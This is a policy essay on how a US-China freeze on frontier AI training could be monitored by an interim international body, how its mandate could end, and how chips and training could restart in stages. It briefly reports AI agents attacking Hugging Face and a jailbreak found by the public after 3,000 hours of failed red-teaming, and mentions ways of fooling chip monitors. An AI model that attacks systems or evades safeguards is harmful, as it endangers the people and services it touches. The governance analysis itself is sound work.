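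The dispute over chips conflicts with both governments' talk of cooperation. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Such controls slow the country that is behind, which would lengthen the response window in a truce, but they also give China a reason to hide the chips it has.

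Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be near the most the relationship can support. He notes that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The wider demand for an international body

Other governments want more. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a joint statement asking UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published that day, lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission as signatories. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government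 publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

This statement is the closest a large group of governments has come to asking for an interim body, but it still falls far short of doing so. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement binds nobody and names no thresholds, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that it does not directly propose a slowdown. A meeting triggered by a model crossing a threshold would also start after somebody has trained the model, which is too late for a freeze.

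The signatories have some practical influence because they include the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, and Singapore, which has many data centres. They do not include Taiwan or South Korea, whose factories make most advanced processors and much of the memory those processors need. The group could help build a register of new chips but could not complete one alone.

In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a letter with a more specific proposal. They want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of serious cyberattacks and to keep a registry of security incidents, which it would eventually make public. Developers would at first have to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. According to Report's *Scientists call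 for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the signatories think voluntary commitments are not enough. A few days earlier, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems, although the Commission's president had signed the September statement.

Inspectors checking containment would need regular access to the buildings where companies train their best models. This access would be a useful start for an interim body, because the inspectors would learn the layout and meet the staff before they had to confirm that training had stopped. Containment alone would not limit capability, since a developer could train a much more powerful model in complete isolation.

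Some companies have accepted part of this. On 9 November, nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits developers to building ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and to supporting independent evaluation where appropriate. It commits governments to providing confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.

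In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. This was reasonable, since it was the only step a company could take alone, but it leaves the harder work of coordination to governments that had mostly refused it.

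### Who could host an interim body

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise AI research and a yearly dialogue on AI among governments. The panel, whose members come from many countries, could help explain why a freeze was needed. But neither institution has inspectors, and their mandates cover only non-military AI, whereas a secret programme would probably be military. The United States also voted against the list of panel members in February 2026, so asking it to accept UN inspectors would add another dispute to an already difficult negotiation.

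The network of government AI safety institutes has more relevant skills. It began in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members test frontier models, and the Paris signatories want it to make the results easier to compare. The United States was a founding member but China was not, so the network is poorly placed to judge Chinese compliance. It also has no power to enter data centres. It could lend testers to an interim body, preferably alongside specialists from Chinese institutions.

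China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal emphasises sharing the technology with developing countries, which many of them would welcome. But no American president is likely to send evidence about American laboratories to an organisation that China founded and hosts, which makes it poorly suited to monitoring a truce. The safety institutes' network has the same problem with the sides reversed.

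A small commission that grew out of the September dialogue seems more promising than any of these. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar body in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials privately discussed suspected violations of their arms agreements. An AI version would need permanent technical staff and a few inspectors from other countries, since one that met only a couple of times a year could not respond to an alarm in time. It would not need a new headquarters or a UN vote, but the two governments would have to shift their talks from risks to limits.

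### Whether the chance is shrinking

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that if governments wait until the danger is obvious before agreeing to a freeze, they might be unable to enforce it. The paper describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to enforce a freeze and rates how easily each could be reversed.

| Reversibility | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms, and the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model | 5 |
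| Difficult | Untracked chips, training spread over many small sites, dependence on AI, and geopolitical change | 6 |
| Reversible | Refusal of international inspection, company influence, weak enforcement, and ways to fool chip monitors | 4 |

A government that refuses inspection can easily reverse that decision, and a new leader or a frightening incident might lead it to do so within a week. But if a dangerous model already existed or chips were already scattered by then, inspectors might have little left to control.

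Barnett's argument depends heavily on the difference between training a model and running it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A freeze that began before anyone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model could therefore concentrate on large clusters and leave ordinary use alone. Once such a model existed, monitors would have to watch small clusters too. Deleting the model would not solve this, because training normally leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

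Barnett includes in this dangerous category any model that could substantially help build a more dangerous one, and treats existing systems as outside it. If existing systems already belong in the category, or come to belong in it before a freeze begins, the rule that people may keep using them would need revision on the first day of the freeze.

According to the paper, nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, which is why it recommends acting early. Its proposals are fairly modest: track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in few places, develop monitoring devices, watch what AI systems can do, and exchange information such as the locations of large data centres. Readers might discount MIRI's sense of urgency because it has long campaigned for a halt, but the reasoning about copies and small clusters does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. The measures would also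 be useful to a government that never wanted a freeze.

### Whether fear could change positions

Barnett acknowledges that leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspection today, but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. Leaders have changed course quickly before. Less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a hotline, and in August 1963 they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

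That was very fast for superpower diplomacy, but it still took longer than the five months that Gan's main example allows between the start of a one-sided freeze and a working successor. Even with that fear, the two sides did not settle their argument over inspections.

The summer of 2026 provides a weaker test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by late September Trump and Xi had agreed on an incident channel. The two governments had been discussing guardrails since May, so the incident may have done no more than speed up those talks. It led Trump to accept a way of communicating but not a rule. In late November, after Meta's chief AI officer published an essay on the risk of humanity losing control, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, but Trump's position had not changed.

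A worse incident would help only if the two governments feared the same thing. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If a Chinese AI agent shut down American hospitals, the White House would have to decide quickly which had happened, and a wrong answer could lead to conflict instead of a truce. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side may misjudge how strong the other is. A tested incident channel could help in the first hours after such an incident.

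Frightened leaders could agree to a truce in a few days, but training inspectors and testing equipment takes months, so a lot depends on what is already in place. The next table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Condition for a handover | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments say AI carries serious risks | Met | Both agreed to a dialogue on them |
| They can contact each other quickly about an incident | Partly met | They agreed on a channel but have published no thresholds |
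| They agree on what a freeze would stop | Unmet | They have not announced even a shared definition of superintelligence |
| Both are willing to stop advancing | Unmet | Trump opposes limits, and Xi has offered none |
| Each would admit the other's inspectors | Unmet | Neither has offered access |
| They agree on who moves first | Unmet | There have been no public talks about an order of steps |
| Inspectors can check compliance without learning too much | Partly met | Seals and counts would work now, but sensors have passed tests only on single chips |
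| Companies would have to cooperate | Partly met | Several have promised independent evaluation, mostly voluntarily |
| Countries that supply chips and equipment would help | Partly met | The Netherlands supports exploring a new institution, but Taiwan and South Korea have not signed |
| Both accept a host | Unmet | Each existing candidate lacks the trust of at least one side |
| Large-scale training is still possible to monitor | Partly met | Most computing power is in large data centres, but untracked chips are spreading |

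## How an interim body's mandate ends

A government deciding whether to let inspectors in will want to know when they will leave. Developers could spend the last months before a known end date preparing to race, but without an end date, a government that joins may be giving up a valuable technology for as long as its rival likes. The parties have to agree at the start on how the mandate will end, because later one of them will gain from delay.

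The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of five powers, shows how an end date can let a country prepare to exceed limits while they still apply. The treaty held new battleships to 35,000 tons and could not end before the last day of 1936, but it did not forbid drawing up plans for larger ships. In the autumn of 1934 the Japanese navy began designing the Yamato, a ship of nearly twice the permitted size, and in December Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. Work on the hull began in November 1937, after the treaty had ended.

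If a freeze has a fixed end date, AI developers could buy chips, collect data and write code beforehand, then start a training run on the first legal day. A fixed date does make a secret breakout less attractive near the end, because in Gan's model a breakout gains nothing unless it succeeds before everyone restarts. But preparation is legal unless the rules restrict it, and such rules would be hard to enforce because a developer can always claim that its new chips are for customers.

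### What could loosen the limits

Lennart Finke's July 2026 paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is one of the few studies of how an AI agreement should end. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that named an achievement that would end the treaty. Most only set out how a single country could leave.

Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria. An accurate condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. The other two criteria are how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind and whether similar conditions have worked before. The ratings below are Finke's, but the example clauses are invented.

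| Type of condition | Example clause | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The limits last until all parties agree to end them | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | The limits end after five years unless a conference renews them | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | A party may leave on four months' notice if an outside state is about to catch up | Low | Low | High | Medium |
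| No AI incidents | The compute threshold rises after two years without an AI accident costing over $1 billion | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Global project | The threshold rises for one joint project once the United States and China have joined it | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | The threshold rises when an expert council finds that developers can explain everything a capable model does | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
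| Later specification | A new organisation proposes conditions within five years, and the parties vote on them | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The medium rating for the accuracy of an incident record seems too high. During a freeze, people would use the same models year after year and learn to avoid their faults, so the record would be weak evidence about a stronger model. Finke makes a similar point and adds that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. The condition would also need a high threshold for damage, because one database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025.

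Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's readiness, is the most accurate type, but tests of it can mislead. In the paper's example, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system answer ten harmful questions, and none found a method that worked on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first test, governments would have loosened the limits just before the defence failed.

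An expert council could weigh many such tests together, but governments might not accept its judgement. Finke imagines asking a council whether the chance of human extinction over 25 years would be substantially lower with the agreement than without it. A government that worried more about unemployment, or was more willing to take risks, could reject the answer even if it trusted the experts.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The paper assumes that the countries involved are all badly frightened of AI, and the order suits that case. Verifiability should probably rank higher for two rivals who distrust each other, because a disputed finding would leave each side to decide for itself when to restart.

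The paper recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for loosening it. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The new organisation should probably be separate from the inspectorate, because inspectors whose jobs depend on the freeze have a reason to find that it is still necessary.

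Five years is a long time for the kind of limit Finke has in mind, which caps training compute but does not ban research. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run at the limit would by the end achieve what would have taken about 240 times as much compute at the start. Most of the loosening of the limit would therefore happen before anyone voted on it.

### A single global project

If all frontier development took place in one project, its members would not have to race each other and could spend more on safety. Everyone else would remain under the old limits. Scher and colleagues also list a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the freeze.

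A clause requiring a particular country to join gives that country a veto over the restart. If the threshold rises only after both the United States and China have joined, whichever is more comfortable with the freeze could refuse to join until it got more of the project's chips, more senior posts or a trade concession. Finke notes this influence and adds that a successful project could become very powerful compared with any single member, which may be enough to deter some governments from ever creating it.

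The clause could instead require only that each country be offered membership on equal terms. The project could then go ahead even if one of the two leading powers refused, but that power would have a strong reason to start its own. Probably no wording avoids both problems. The veto is more dangerous once the response window has become short than while the truce is stable.

### Plan A's date and MIRI's council

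The 2040 restart in Plan A depends less on the date than on people becoming very certain that their AI systems are trustworthy. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the plan's text, describes the timing as "just for narrative flow". Once people are certain, they give the systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. If the systems then advised waiting until 2100 to build superintelligence, the blog's author would wait. A government that did not trust the AI systems would have no independent way to check whether the condition had been met.

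An interim body would sooner face a decision like the first restart in Plan A. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, an unofficial guide, the plan begins with a worldwide halt to new training. Training resumes after long negotiations, once companies have opened their research to outsiders. Both countries then raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, until they pause at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s.

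Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons not to prolong the freeze for generations. Treaties break down, as the limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals did after only a few decades. Better chips and algorithms make hidden projects easier. The plan's team calculates that a government that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade.

The MIRI agreement has no end date. It provides for a review conference every three years, and its two-member council decides on any loosening of the restrictions. Scher and colleagues sketch a fifth stage, in which the world works on AI safety, unemployment and concentrated power, and a sixth, in which it uses the solutions to build superintelligence.

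Some supporters of Plan A complain that the MIRI agreement lacks an exit plan. Its defenders reply that it creates a body that can relax the rules once developers present convincing evidence of safety, and that people who know more than we do now should decide what counts as convincing. The critics answer that a body approving new models one at a time would be running something very like Plan A. They also think a ban on AI research would slow the safety work needed before the rules could be relaxed.

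The defenders are right that nobody can write a reliable safety test today. But if the United States found the evidence convincing and China did not, the limits would stay, and the United States could lawfully escape them only by withdrawing.

The MIRI draft makes withdrawal very unattractive. A country must give 12 months' notice, say that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and give up or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. Other members may still attack its projects afterwards. A government that believed its survival was at stake would be very unlikely to give up its chips first. It would be more likely to break the agreement without notice, and its rivals would then lose the 12 months' warning.

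Finke's figure of four months seems more realistic. It is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that has started building one. It would also give a rival that needs a month to restart enough time to do so, provided the limits applied until the last day.

### Intelsat's temporary terms

When parties can't agree on a successor, an interim body may last indefinitely, like the test-ban Preparatory Commission, or end before anything replaces it, as the Lebanon force was about to do in late 2026. Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, avoided both outcomes.

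In August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries set up Intelsat under interim agreements. The terms strongly favoured the Americans, who had the rockets and most of the technology. Comsat, an American company, managed the system and began with 61 per cent of the investment and the votes. New members could dilute its share, but not below about half, so no decision could pass without its support.

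The other countries accepted this because it was temporary. The agreements required a report on permanent terms by the start of 1969 and a conference soon afterwards, and kept the interim terms in force until permanent ones replaced them. The negotiators aimed to finish by 1970 but took until 1971, and the permanent agreement came into force in February 1973. It gave every member government a vote in an assembly, capped any one member's vote on the governing board at 40 per cent, and transferred management from Comsat to international staff over about six years.

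The United States had good reasons to give up control. An international call needs a ground station at each end, so the network became more valuable as more countries joined, and those countries would not accept an American majority forever. The permanent agreement also tied each member's share to its use of the satellites, a formula everyone could check. This left the United States as the largest shareholder because it was the heaviest user.

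An interim AI body could copy some of these arrangements. Temporary terms might let the leading country hold more seats or keep more of its secrets, in return for a fixed date on which talks about equal terms must start. A rule that the old mandate continues during the talks would prevent a legal gap like the one that threatened Lebanon.

The incentives are much less favourable for an AI freeze than they were for Intelsat, whose members could finish three years late because the satellites worked and nobody gained by leaving. In Gan's main example, a mutual pause can be sustained for less than 19 months. A rule that continues the mandate would therefore keep inspectors legally in place long after the two countries had stopped wanting to pay for them, so talks on permanent terms should begin in the first months.

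Intelsat's formula also has no obvious equivalent here. If votes depended on how many chips a country declared, both countries would have a reason to declare their chips honestly, but also to build more.

### The chips waiting at the end

Chips that accumulate during a freeze could make the restart very fast. The next table applies Gan's equations and growth rates to a leader that stops at the start of the transition from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Without the freeze, this transition would have taken 18 months.

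| Length of freeze | Computing power at restart | Time to finish at full speed | Chips to keep sealed at first to preserve the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 4× | 11.2 months | 75% |
| 2 years | 16× | 6.5 months | 94% |
| 3 years | 64× | 3.6 months | 98% |
| 5 years | 1,024× | 29 days | 99.9% |

The last column assumes that inspectors would then release chips at the rate they used to arrive. If inspectors held the active stock at its pre-freeze level, the transition would take about 32 months. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them, so the growth might be slower.

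A fast restart after a pause is not necessarily more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates two effects of a pause on the risk from a single developer. During the pause, the developer is exposed to the dangers of the model it already has. After it resumes with more chips, it spends less time at each later and more dangerous stage. Even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, the pause lowers the overall risk if it begins before about month 12.8 of the transition, but raises it if it begins later.

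This result depends on the assumption that doubling the speed of development doubles the danger per month but leaves the danger per step unchanged, which seems doubtful. People need time to test a model, notice a problem and decide what to do, and a developer that finished the transition in 29 days would have little time for any of this. The paper acknowledges that if danger rises faster than speed, the extra chips could make an early pause harmful too.

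The simplest remedy is to limit chip production from the beginning. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter proposed this as an alternative to suppressing better algorithms, and thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Plan A instead involves building many more data centres. A co-author argues that this makes sense only if larger models bring big benefits early, verification is reliable, and the two countries would destroy the chips if the deal collapsed. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the argument fails if any of these three conditions is not met.

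Sealing the chips at the end would also be difficult if the economy depended on them. In Plan A, only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview about the plan. No government could switch off most of its chips in that situation. Sealing them would be much easier for an interim body after a year or two, especially if its inspectors had sealed new chips on arrival.

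### A restart in stages

Governments should first lift the limits they can most easily reimpose. Inspectors can reseal a chip, but nobody can withdraw a published algorithm. The first stage could therefore permit larger training runs at declared sites, using methods that developers had before the freeze. Restrictions on new research would be lifted later, and the ban on large unmonitored clusters last.

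If the compute threshold tripled every six months, it would take about three and a half years to rise from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Each increase would help developers roughly as much as a year of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate. The months between increases would be for testing the new models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends formal checkpoints, at which developers must make a positive case that the next stage is safe before beginning it. If two rival countries shared a checkpoint, either government could delay the next increase, but the delay should bind both and expire after a few months unless it produced new evidence. Without that time limit, the country that preferred the freeze could prolong it indefinitely.

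Inspectors would have a harder job during the restart than during the freeze. A sensor that raises an alarm whenever a chip trains a model is very useful while all large-scale training is forbidden. Once some of it is legal, inspectors have to check how large each run is and whether the developer is using the declared method, which means re-running samples of work and reading code. They would need to test those techniques before the first increase.

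The two governments would also have to agree in advance on how to release the sealed chips. If each unsealed the same percentage, the country that had built more during the freeze would pull further ahead. If each unsealed the same number, the country with fewer chips would catch up. Releasing them in proportion to each side's stock on the first day would reward neither for building more, and the body would already have those figures in its baseline.

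Governments should keep the chip register and the inspectors' right of entry after the final increase. If a new model turned out to be dangerous, they could then reinstate the freeze within days, without first having to find all the chips.
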